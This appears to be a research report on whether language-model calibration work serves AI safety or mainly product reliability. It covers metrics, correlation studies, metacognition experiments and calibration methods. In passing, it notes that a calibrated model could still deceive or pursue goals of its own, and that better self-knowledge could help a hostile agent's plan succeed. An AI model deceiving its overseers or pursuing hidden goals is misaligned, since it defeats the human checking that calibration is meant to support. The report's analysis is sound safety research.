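# Does Language-Model Calibration Research Improve AI Safety or Mainly Product Reliability?

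## Calibration and the dispute over its place in safety work

Language models, which power chatbots and AI agents, produce text by predicting which words come next. A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. Researchers can read this confidence from the model's internal probabilities, estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer recurs, or ask the model to state it as a number. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are correct.

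Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, states 80% confidence in every answer and gets 600 right, making it overconfident by 20 percentage points. Its developers could close the gap by teaching it enough to get 800 right, or by lowering its confidence to 60% without changing its answers. Much of the dispute over calibration's place in AI safety stems from this choice. People who worry about making AI systems more powerful can welcome the confidence adjustment but be wary of teaching the model more.

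Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p between 0 and 1, Pr(answer correct | confidence = p) = p. Nobody has enough answers at exactly 73% to check this directly. Researchers therefore sort the answers by confidence into K bins, often ten of equal size, and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The average gap is the calibration error:

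(1/K) × Σ |accuracy of bin − average confidence of bin|

A root-mean-square (RMS) version squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end, so that large gaps weigh more.

A model can have zero calibration error and still give confidence scores that are nearly useless. If the model in the example lowered its confidence to 60% on every answer, the error would vanish, but a user still couldn't tell which 400 answers to distrust. The scores would lack discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a second model also gets 600 right, but gives 90% confidence on 500 answers (450 of them correct) and 30% on the other 500 (150 correct). It is also perfectly calibrated, and its user can tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both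 calibration and discrimination. Lower scores are better. The overconfident model scores 0.28, the one that always gives 60% scores 0.24, and the discriminating one scores 0.15.

Calibration is distinct from accuracy, truthfulness and honesty. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and a model with low accuracy is well calibrated if its confidence is equally low. Truthfulness is saying what is true. Honesty is saying what one believes, so an honest model can say something false that it believes, and a dishonest model can say something true that it believes is false. Unlike truthfulness and honesty, calibration is a property only of many answers taken together.

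### How safety researchers came to the subject, 2021–2022

Machine-learning researchers had studied the calibration of image and text classifiers for years before anyone connected it to the risks of advanced AI. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) made an early safety case for it. This roadmap sorted the field's open problems into four groups and placed calibration under monitoring, the work of spotting hazards in AI systems. It argued that people in charge of a system need to know when to trust it and when to override it, and that those who cannot tell may defer too much and give up too much control. Hendrycks and colleagues considered calibration harder on data unlike anything in training than on familiar kinds of test data.

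A month later, in *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) came to calibration through a different concern, that AI systems that choose statements for their effect could tell personalised falsehoods to millions of people. They drew the distinction used above between truthful and honest systems, and preferred truthfulness as a public standard because an outsider can check a statement against the world without first settling what a model believes. A rule that required only honesty would also have a loophole, since a system with strong incentives to say something false could comply by coming to believe it.

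*Truthful AI* lists calibration as one property of a "broadly truthful" system, along with not lying, not misleading people with true statements, and being clear and informative. Evans and colleagues judged this set of properties too vague to enforce and settled on the narrower standard that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. Confidence still matters under this standard, because a statement that is more likely true than not might still breach it if the system expressed far more confidence than the statement deserved.

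*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tested verbalized confidence, which the model states in its answer as "61%" or "medium". Earlier work had mostly measured confidence by the probabilities that a model gives to particular words. But a claim that can be phrased in many ways has its probability split among those phrasings, so a low probability may only reflect the variety of wording. The experiments used GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, and 21 types of arithmetic task. Arithmetic was suitable because GPT-3 and people find different sums hard, so the model could not succeed by imitating human hedging.

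Lin and colleagues measured how often GPT-3 was right on each sub-type of addition and subtraction problem, then trained it on about 10,000 examples to state that frequency as its confidence, leaving its answers unchanged. They tested it on other kinds of problems. On questions with several correct answers, its stated confidence had an average calibration error of 16.4 points, compared with 33.7 for confidence read from word probabilities and 31.1 for a baseline that always gave the same number. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worst, with an error of 19.0 points, compared with 9.4 for word probabilities and 8.5 for the constant baseline. The constant did well there partly because those problems were about as hard for GPT-3 as the ones in training. The experiment showed that a model can learn to state useful confidence in words, but left it fairly unclear how well that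 skill transfers to other kinds of questions.

Lin and colleagues were motivated by an interest in making models honest. They reasoned that an honest model could tell people if it had a mistaken or malign internal state, and people could then act. They conceded that a model might be calibrated without being honest if it copied a well-calibrated person whose beliefs it did not share, but they thought this unlikely in a model that stayed calibrated across diverse questions.

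Two months later, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the largest of the early studies, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). It tested models on two self-assessment tasks. In the first, the model answers a question, then sees the question and its answer together and judges whether the answer is true or false. The probability it assigns to "true" is called P(True). In the second, the model sees only the question and estimates the probability that it will answer correctly, called P(IK), for "I know". To train P(IK), the researchers sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions and taught the model to predict the share that were correct.

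Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With twenty examples, the calibration became reasonable, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, at least on tasks with short answers.

P(IK) was well calibrated on trivia, which it was trained on, but unreliable on other tasks. Kadavath and colleagues measured discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a question the model can answer ranks above one it cannot; guessing scores 0.5. A 52-billion-parameter model trained only on trivia scored 0.86 on new trivia questions, 0.93 on arithmetic, 0.62 on mathematical word problems and 0.61 on story completion. Adding story completion and two other kinds of task to the training raised the story-completion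 score to 0.85. On tasks outside its training, the model was mostly underconfident. P(IK) did generalise to source material in the prompt, although nobody had trained the model to take account of it. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave itself an 18% chance of knowing the answer, and 78% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia article.

A model could score well without self-knowledge by learning which questions are hard for everyone. To check for this, the team compared two models of equal size, trained on different data, on questions that only one of them got right. Each model's confidence was about six points higher on the questions that only it could answer, which shows some self-knowledge, but not much.

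Two incidental findings from the same study matter more to this dispute than its headline results. First, calibration improved in almost all cases as models grew, without anyone working on it. Second, post-training, the stage that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant, made the models appear badly miscalibrated, although rescaling their probabilities with a single constant largely fixed this on three evaluations. Kadavath and colleagues also acknowledged that their methods did not distinguish the truth from what people generally say, and did not address models that learn to deceive.

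All these results come from models far weaker than anything on sale today, so their numbers are little guide to current systems. Researchers still disagree, however, about what calibration is for. The 2021 roadmap treated it as a monitoring tool, Evans and colleagues as a component of truthfulness, and both teams that ran experiments as a component of honesty. (Kadavath and colleagues used "honesty" as an umbrella term that included truthfulness.) Whether calibration helps safety has no single answer, because a project can succeed by one of these standards and fail by another.

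### The demand that safety work beat the default

By mid-2022, part of the field wanted a stricter test of what counted as safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) is a guide for researchers who want to reduce existential risk, the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's potential. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a more capable system makes fewer blunders but can also do more damage, either on its own or when misused. They conclude that advances in general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and sequential decision-making, have a mixed effect on safety.

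Many safety scores rise along with general capability. A team might improve a model's score on a safety measure without changing anything else, or it might do so by making the whole model smarter. The second approach produces a capabilities externality, a gain in general capability as a side effect of pursuing a safety goal, and it is hard to say whether it makes the world safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of image classifiers, which get better at flagging unfamiliar inputs as their ordinary accuracy improves. A method that merely raises accuracy therefore continues a trend already under way in the field.

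Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. This is called differential safety progress. To show it, they say, researchers should measure how much a method changes both its safety metric and the usual indicators of general capability. More cautious researchers should look for methods that leave those indicators roughly unchanged. Some researchers reply that studying certain long-term safety problems requires stronger models. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected problems do not require them, and that safety researchers can leave building stronger models to the many people already doing it.

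This analysis divides truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty. Accuracy plainly advances general capability, so the analysis recommends that people who want a clear gain in safety work on calibration and honesty instead.

The guide's notion of an externality covers effects on capability but not commercial effects. A model that sells better because customers can rely on its confidence has not become more capable in this sense, so anyone who objects to faster adoption needs a separate argument. The word "default" also has two meanings here, since calibration may improve by itself as models grow, and it may improve because other people are paid to work on it. The suggested measurements address the first possibility. For the second, the guide offers only the general rule that a researcher adds less to a crowded problem.

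### The 2022 assessment

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), a post for readers already concerned with existential risk, puts rough numbers on that rule. It rates each research area from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Calibration falls under "Interpretable Uncertainty", along with related aims such as confidence intervals and conditional forecasts in plain sentences ("60% if B also happens, 25% if it does not").

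The case for calibration as safety work rests on a comparison with a chemical plant, where operators who find that the dials are badly calibrated stop looking at them and miss warnings. People who run AI systems would likewise learn to ignore confidence figures they cannot rely on or interpret, making the combined system of humans and machines more hazardous. Woodside and Hendrycks add that reliable confidence figures could trigger a fail-safe or a cautious fallback, and that they make it easier to combine several AI components into one system. They also argue that an AI stand-in for human values should account for uncertainty about ethics, because a system that optimises hard for a confident but mistaken version of those values could do great harm.

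The ratings were modest, as a comparison with some of the other areas makes plain.

| Research area | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable uncertainty (including calibration) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Calibration scored two for importance because it is a significant part of making models interpretable. It got the lowest mark for neglectedness because many people were already working on it, roughly three times as many as on anomaly detection by the raters' guess. They made an exception for calibration against adversaries and for newer ways of expressing uncertainty, which hardly anyone was studying. Tractability got two because there were projects ready to start and the field was making progress. Honesty research, anomaly detection and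 adversarial robustness all score at least as high as calibration on every count in this table. A funder who accepted the ratings in 2022 would have had little reason to put calibration first.

Woodside and Hendrycks concluded that calibration research by default leaves capabilities unchanged, which counted in its favour as safety work. Many calibration methods adjust only a finished model's confidence and leave its internal representations and accuracy alone. Woodside and Hendrycks also warned that safety researchers should not use the Brier score as their main summary, because it tracks accuracy much more closely than calibration error does.

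The conclusion fits some methods better than others, so the qualifier "by default" already mattered in 2022. Rescaling a trained model's probabilities cannot add to its knowledge. But both 2022 experiments retrained their models, and Lin and colleagues noted that training for calibration may in general also improve accuracy, though they thought a large improvement was unlikely on their arithmetic tasks.

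The post also lists criticisms, which its authors do not necessarily share. The main one is that calibration helps operators and inspectors but does not directly reduce hazards inherent in the model. In the chemical plant, the inherent hazard is the toxic material in the tank, and a better dial does not make it less toxic. Similarly, correcting a model's confidence does not remove any dangerous goals it has.

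Hendrycks and Mazeika partly answer this by arguing that risk depends on exposure and vulnerability as well as on the hazard itself. Monitoring lowers exposure, and accidents in complex systems usually have several contributing causes, so work that acts indirectly can still improve safety. This seems right, but it depends on people checking the monitoring results and acting on them, an assumption that the chemical-plant comparison relies on but does not support.

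### Two positions

The strongest case for calibration as safety work is that people cannot check everything AI systems produce, and the share they can check shrinks as the systems do more. Trustworthy confidence is the most direct guide to which outputs need checking, especially on questions where nobody yet has the right answer. A model's reports about its own knowledge also cannot be honest if it has no estimate of which answers are likely to be right. Developers can improve calibration without making the model more powerful, which is true of very few safety improvements.

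The opposing argument is that safety funding for calibration pays for improvements that would have happened anyway. Every company that sells a language model wants it to stop being confidently wrong, and calibration has tended to improve with scale. The extra work makes the product more dependable, so people trust it more and check it less. In the online question session *AMA on Truthful AI*, a reader asked Evans and his co-authors how they would weigh the benefits of increased trust in AI systems against its drawbacks, and the same question applies to calibration. The failures that most worry safety researchers involve models that deceive or pursue goals of their own, and a perfectly calibrated model could still do either.

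Whether calibration research improves AI safety or mainly product reliability depends on the project, and the order of the tests matters. The first test is measurement, because a score that merely rises with general capability is no evidence of differential progress. A correlation study of safety benchmarks bears directly on this. The second test is whether the method changes only the model's confidence or also its abilities. The third is additionality, the share of a result that would not have happened without the project, which depends on how much industry and universities already do. A project that passes these tests must still serve a safety purpose, and the two proposed are honesty and human oversight. The last tests are the project's effects on reliance, meaning how far people act on a system's output without checking it, and on powerful AI agents, for which better self-knowledge might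 prevent accidents or make a hostile plan more likely to succeed. The report then applies all of these tests to three research proposals.

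## Measuring calibration separately from general capability

The measurement test depends mostly on two scores, RMS calibration error and the Brier score. Either can be used to compare two versions of the same model. Across different models, however, the Brier score mostly tracks accuracy, and recent evidence suggests that calibration error often does too.

### What the two scores contain

Let c be the confidence in an answer and y the outcome, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Let acc(c) be the share of right answers among those with confidence c, and let E stand for the average over all answers. Then:

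RMS calibration error = √E[(acc(c) − c)²]

Brier score = E[(c − y)²]

Among the answers with confidence c, a share acc(c) are right and contribute (1 − c)² each to the Brier score, while the rest contribute c² each. Averaging and rearranging splits the score into two terms:

Brier score = E[(acc(c) − c)²] + E[acc(c) × (1 − acc(c))]

The calibration term, on the left, is the square of the RMS calibration error. The refinement term, on the right, is small when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. It equals a × (1 − a), where a is the model's overall accuracy, minus the variance of acc(c). A model that is already right more than half the time can therefore lower its refinement term without becoming better calibrated, either by getting more answers right or by separating its right answers from its wrong ones more sharply.

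Suppose model A is right 60% of the time and always gives 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time and always gives 100%. A has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.24. B has a calibration error of 0.10 and a Brier score of 0.10, so it has the better Brier score (lower is better) although it is worse calibrated. The Brier score can also favor a weaker model. Model C guesses among four options and always gives 25% confidence, yet its score of 0.19 is better than A's. A calibrated model that always gives the same confidence has a Brier score of a × (1 − a), where a is its accuracy, and this is largest when accuracy is 50%.

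| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | RMS calibration error | Calibration term | Refinement term | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 90% | always 100% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| C | 25% | always 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.5 |
| D | 60% | 90% on half, 30% on half | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.81 |

Calibration error is also insufficient on its own, because it is zero for both A and D, the discriminating model described earlier. Only a measure of discrimination separates them.

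The usual measure is AUROC, here the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A gives every answer the same confidence, so it scores 0.5. Three quarters of D's right answers have 90% confidence and seven eighths of its wrong answers have 30%, so it scores 0.81. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If D halved all of them, its AUROC would still be 0.81 but it would no longer be calibrated, so a project has to report both AUROC and calibration.

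### The *Safetywashing* study

The best-known attempt to separate safety scores from capability is *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They ran 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have had no post-training, on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varied most across models, and took this as each model's capability score. It accounted for 71% of the variation in test scores among the chat models and 78% among the base models.

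Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and correlated the rankings. On their scale, 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation and −100% means the reverse order. They counted correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average among the chat models.

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with general capability. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, had an 81.2% correlation with capability among chat models, so a developer could raise them just by training a bigger model. Sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's opinion back, got worse as chat models became more capable (a correlation of −66.8%).

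The correlation between calibration and general capability depended on which score was used. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, RMS calibration error had a correlation with general capability of 20.1% for chat models and 2.5% for base models, while the Brier score had correlations of 95.5% and 98.6%. For image classifiers, the correlations were 15.2% for RMS calibration error and 98.5% for the Brier score. RMS calibration error was also 11.5% higher on average for chat models than for base models, which suggests that post-training worsens calibration.

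Ren and colleagues correlated each model's calibration with its accuracy on the same test, rather than with the capability score they used for the study's other measures. The substitution probably matters little for MMLU, where accuracy had a correlation of 83% with the capability score for chat models and 93% for base models. But the headline figures come only from MMLU, and the appendix has less clear-cut results for the other two tests, PIQA (physical common sense) and MedQA (medical exam questions).

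| Correlation of RMS calibration error with accuracy | MMLU | PIQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 2.5% | 31.9% | 41.2% |
| Chat models | 20.1% | 47.9% | 38.6% |
| Base models, rescaled | −35.9% | −11.1% | 12.4% |
| Chat models, rescaled | −8.2% | −7.0% | 31.0% |

(A positive figure means that more accurate models were better calibrated. "Rescaled" means that the researchers first adjusted each model's probabilities with a single constant.)

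Two of the six unadjusted correlations exceed the study's own 40% threshold. Ren and colleagues judged that the choice of test made no significant difference, which is statistically fair, because with 26 models and no true relation, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±39% about one time in twenty. But the same uncertainty means that a correlation of 20.1% on one test is weak evidence that the true correlation is low. The Brier result is much stronger, since all six of its unadjusted correlations are between 83% and 99%.

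The study's advice to use RMS calibration error and avoid the Brier score goes too far when it extends to comparing methods on a single model. If a method doesn't change the model's answers, accuracy stays constant, so the Brier score can change only through calibration or discrimination. The Brier score is arguably the better summary for that comparison, because models A and D would have the same RMS calibration error.

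### What a low correlation can establish

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation with capability does not by itself make a benchmark good. A score produced by rolling dice would also have a low correlation. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post accompanying the study, argues that problems that shrink as models improve can be left to the people improving the models, and that safety researchers should work on the rest. A low correlation can identify calibration as a problem that scale won't solve, but whether solving it would make anyone safer needs a separate argument.

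In the comments on the post, a reader called nostalgebraist questioned the use of correlations, arguing that a score is easy to misuse when it rises a lot with capability. The slope of the line measures that directly, whereas rank correlations ignore the size of a change. If ten models' calibration error fell from 10.0 to 9.1 points in exact order of capability, the correlation would be 100%, even though scale had barely reduced the error. Replying for himself rather than his co-authors, adamk said that they had used correlations mainly to have one standard measure. He largely accepted that a benchmark with a high correlation and a shallow slope may still reveal real safety work.

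Another commenter, shash42, objected that the correlations describe how companies happened to build past models. Newer models are more capable and may also have had more safety work, which would create a correlation that scale did not cause. Researchers could also lower a correlation by choosing models that have had a lot of safety training. adamk agreed that the correlations are not intrinsic to a benchmark and might not hold for more capable models. In an example from the post itself, TruthfulQA seemed less correlated with scale when models were weaker.

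That concession matters a lot now because the models in the study are old. The chat models included Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen 1.5, and Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from early 2024, had the highest capability score. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The main analysis left out closed commercial models, partly because their internal probabilities are hard to get.

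Other studies of internal probabilities give mixed results on whether calibration improves with scale. Kadavath and colleagues found that it improved with size in almost every case within one company's family of models. *Safetywashing* compared many families, where differences in training can hide such a trend. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examines calibration over the meaning of an answer rather than its exact wording. In the settings where its theory predicts good calibration, more capable models were no better calibrated than weaker ones. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) studies a less closely related property, whether a model's uncertainty matches the text it generates. The mismatch changed predictably with model size but shrank slowly on some kinds of text. Whether scale improves calibration therefore depends on what researchers measure and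 which models they compare.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the calibration part of *Safetywashing* on models from 2025 or 2026. The nearest follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. It did not cover calibration, but its results show that correlations from small samples can be unreliable. Two of the safety scores had a correlation of −64% across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 2% across 18 models. A quarter of random seven-model subsets gave correlations of at least 50%, positive or negative.

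Published figures allow a rough check. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The main score was the Brier score, which *Safetywashing* had advised against using to compare models.

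When the 15 models are ranked by the published figures, accuracy has a 91% correlation with the Brier score, as expected, and an 81% correlation with calibration error. The second figure is far above the 20.1% in the older study. The sample is small, and five of the 15 entries are variants of GPT-5, so the exact size of that correlation means little. Still, the result does not support treating calibration error as independent of capability.

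ffrench-Constant and colleagues themselves emphasise that accuracy and calibration diverge, because the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That example is thin. Gemini and the winner, Claude Opus 4.6, both had a Brier score of 0.103, and only unrounded figures separated them.

More accurate models probably look better calibrated because of how calibration error is calculated. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives every answer the same confidence q and has accuracy a. While the model is overconfident, its calibration error is q − a, so any gain in accuracy reduces the error by the same amount even though the model's confidence has not changed. In the paper's experiments on open models, the more accurate model's apparent calibration advantage tended to grow with the accuracy gap between the two models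 being compared (the correlation had a magnitude of 67%).

Stated confidence often changes little with model size. In the experiments for *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), median stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100% for every model and test. Larger models had less calibration error because their accuracy rose towards their stated confidence, which barely changed.

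Larger models show signs of the same pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, calculates RMS calibration error on the exam from the models' stated confidence. In its February 2026 results, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 45.9% accuracy and a calibration error of 50 points, while Llama 4 Maverick had 5.7% and 83 points. Accuracy and calibration error add up to between 80 and 96 points for each of the eight models in the main table, which is roughly what one would expect if they all stated high confidence whether or not their answers were right. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from errors in the exam, since an outside investigation suggested that around 30% of its answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

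The old and new results may differ because they measure confidence differently. Ren and colleagues read confidence from internal probabilities, which tend to fall when a model is unsure. If confidence falls along with accuracy, calibration error need not shrink as models improve. But if a model's stated confidence stays near 90%, changes in calibration error come from changes in accuracy. No study has tested this explanation by applying both methods to the same recent models.

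### Comparing models at equal accuracy

Yang and colleagues propose several ways to control for accuracy in the comparison. One is to keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another is to reweight the more accurate model's answers. To compare model B (90% accurate) with model A (60% accurate), for example, each of B's right answers would count for 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and each of its wrong answers for 0.4/0.1, or 4. B's weighted accuracy is then 60%, the same as A's. Its calibration error and Brier score both rise from 0.10 to 0.40, so A now scores better on both.

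Such reversals were common in their data. When they compared small and large models from the same family, controlling for accuracy changed which model looked better calibrated in up to 53% of cases, depending on the method and the score. For models with and without extended reasoning, the figure reached 65% in one setting. Part of the calibration advantage credited to larger or reasoning models is therefore just accuracy. A weakness of reweighting is that it assumes a strong model's confidence on its few wrong answers shows how it would behave if it were wrong more often, but the model might well be less confident on harder questions.

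Even without such adjustments, accuracy does not fully explain calibration error. In the *ConfidenceBench* results, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both right about 69% of the time, but their calibration errors were 0.198 and 0.096. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting were both right about 75% of the time, with errors of 0.141 and 0.078. Something other than accuracy must cause these roughly twofold differences, and a calibration project could target it.

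The cleanest way for a project to pass the measurement test is to hold the model's answers fixed and report calibration error and AUROC before and after applying its method. If the method also changes the answers, the project should report accuracy too and compare the two versions at equal accuracy. Lower calibration error in a new model than in an older, weaker one is not evidence of differential progress.

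### Whether self-knowledge comes with capability

Discrimination is the more useful property for anyone deciding which answers to check. It requires the model to have some internal signal of what it knows, so lowering the model's confidence across the board cannot produce it. If that signal grows stronger as models improve, general progress may produce the most valuable part of what calibration research seeks, even without that research.

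Testing for the signal is difficult because a model can produce plausible statements about itself by imitating human writing. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) avoided self-reports by borrowing an idea from research on animals, which cannot describe their uncertainty but can decline a hard trial. Metacognition is the ability to monitor and control one's own mental states. The study covered 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025.

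A baseline test first showed which questions each model could answer. In the "Delegate Game", the model then saw how often a fictional teammate had been right on 50 earlier questions. It could answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate, and the goal was for the two to get as many right as possible. A model with access to its own confidence should keep the questions it can answer and pass the others to the teammate.

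A model might also succeed just by noticing that a question looks hard. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely a model's decision to answer matched its success on the baseline test after controlling for the question's length, topic, human-rated difficulty and similar cues. Many models showed a statistically significant correlation, but the highest in any of the four question sets was 0.3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

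A more sensitive analysis compared the models' decisions with how evenly they had spread their probabilities over the possible answers in the baseline test. This measures only whether a model uses the signal it has, even if that signal is a poor guide to the truth. The best model reached nearly 0.5 on this measure. The signal was often poor, with the AUROC of the models' internal probabilities ranging from 0.5 to 0.75.

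Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that played the delegation game well enough for its team to beat the better member working alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Most teams did substantially worse than their better member. Asking the models directly how confident they were gave weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the game did. Compared with their delegation decisions, the models' stated confidence followed surface signs of difficulty more closely and, in most cases, their internal uncertainty less closely.

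Newer models did better. The trend was significant in three of the four question sets, and Ackerman (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, also reported a significant trend over release date. This is the best available evidence that self-knowledge improves without special effort, but it doesn't separate the effects of model size, training data and post-training. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, found large differences between companies' models. Claude models did better than their general ability would suggest, Gemini models did worse, and GPT-4.1 scored below the older GPT-4o. Capability alone would not explain these differences. The reports suggest post-training as a likely cause, but they did not test this by training models in different ways.

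Other researchers doubt that models can report this kind of self-knowledge. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for it in models' confidence ratings and found no significant evidence in any subject. Mathematics seemed to be an exception until they noticed that reasoning models were trying to solve the problem before rating their confidence. Their finding is compatible with the Delegate Game results, since a model may act on a weak signal that it cannot report. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) also concludes that the extent of these abilities remains unclear.

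The evidence suggests that models gain some self-knowledge as they become more capable, but slowly and unevenly. That weakens the case for a project whose only result is that a new model predicts its own errors somewhat better than an old one. Work on the large differences between models of similar ability could still be worthwhile, if it improves discrimination more than the next release would have anyway. Nobody has yet measured this default improvement in the strongest models of late 2026.

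## What calibration methods change in a model

A developer can lower a model's calibration error by rescaling the finished model's probabilities, asking it the same question many times, or retraining it. These approaches differ in how much they can add to the model's abilities, and some retraining methods from 2026 use a model's confidence to improve its answers.

### Rescaling a finished model's probabilities

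Temperature scaling, the simplest method, became standard after *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed how much image classifiers needed it. The paper compared a small network with a 1998 design to a 110-layer network with a 2016 design. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. A likely reason is that a network that already labels its training images correctly can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

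A classifier gives each possible answer k a raw score z_k and then converts the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

probability of answer k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

The sum runs over all possible answers j. Setting T to 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a higher T evens them out. If three answers have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 1, and 51%, 31% and 19% at T = 2.

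Dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps their order, so the most probable answer and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) proved in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear rescaling of the scores has this property. More flexible methods mix the scores of different answers, which can put a different answer first.

To choose T, developers take a fresh set of questions with known answers and find the value that makes the correct answers most probable. The calculation is easy because T is the only unknown. But the method fails if the model gets every question in the set right, because the best T is then zero, which means total confidence. Mattei and Loureiro warn that a small set can make an overconfident model worse in this way.

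Temperature scaling does little for discrimination. When only two answers are possible, it cannot change which questions the model is most confident about. With more answers, the order can shift somewhat, but the method adds no information about which answers are wrong. Guo and colleagues assumed that the model would face the same kind of data after calibration as before. A temperature fitted to easy questions will probably leave the model overconfident on hard ones, which limits the method's value for monitoring AI systems in unfamiliar situations.

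The guarantee about accuracy applies to a model that always gives its top answer. Language models usually pick each next word at random according to its probability, so changing the temperature during generation changes what the model writes. Users often do this to make the text more or less varied. A developer who wants to correct only the confidence has to apply the new temperature to the reported probabilities, not to text generation.

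### Confidence from repeated sampling

Another way to measure a model's confidence without retraining is to ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, researchers at Apple asked models each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was right. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy.

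The experiments covered models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, although nobody had trained them to be.

The proposed explanation starts from how base models learn. Pretraining penalises a model according to how little probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability c, and that answer is right a share a of the time. If all other answers count as one, the average penalty is:

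−a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

The average penalty is smallest when the model's confidence c equals its accuracy a. A model that is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time has an average penalty of 0.696, which would fall to 0.673 if it lowered its confidence to 60%. Long training should make such easy improvements, and the Apple researchers proved that a model with none left is calibrated. They have only partial proofs that training makes these improvements and that a model can make them one word at a time.

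To lower its confidence in "Paris", a model has to make every phrasing of that answer, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris", less likely from the first word onwards. It can do this only if it can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing. It doesn't have to identify the correct answer. The researchers tested this by training a small add-on to predict each model's distribution of answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions were easy to predict were also better calibrated.

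Reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce high-reward responses, removes the pressure towards calibration. If "Paris" has a 60% chance of being rewarded and every other answer has a lower chance, the model gets the most reward by answering "Paris" every time. Its sampled confidence rises to 100% while its accuracy stays at 60%. Many of the post-trained models in the study were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident. In the cleanest comparison, between three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model, the base version and a version trained to imitate example responses were fairly well calibrated. The third version, which was also trained on people's preferences between responses, was much worse calibrated.

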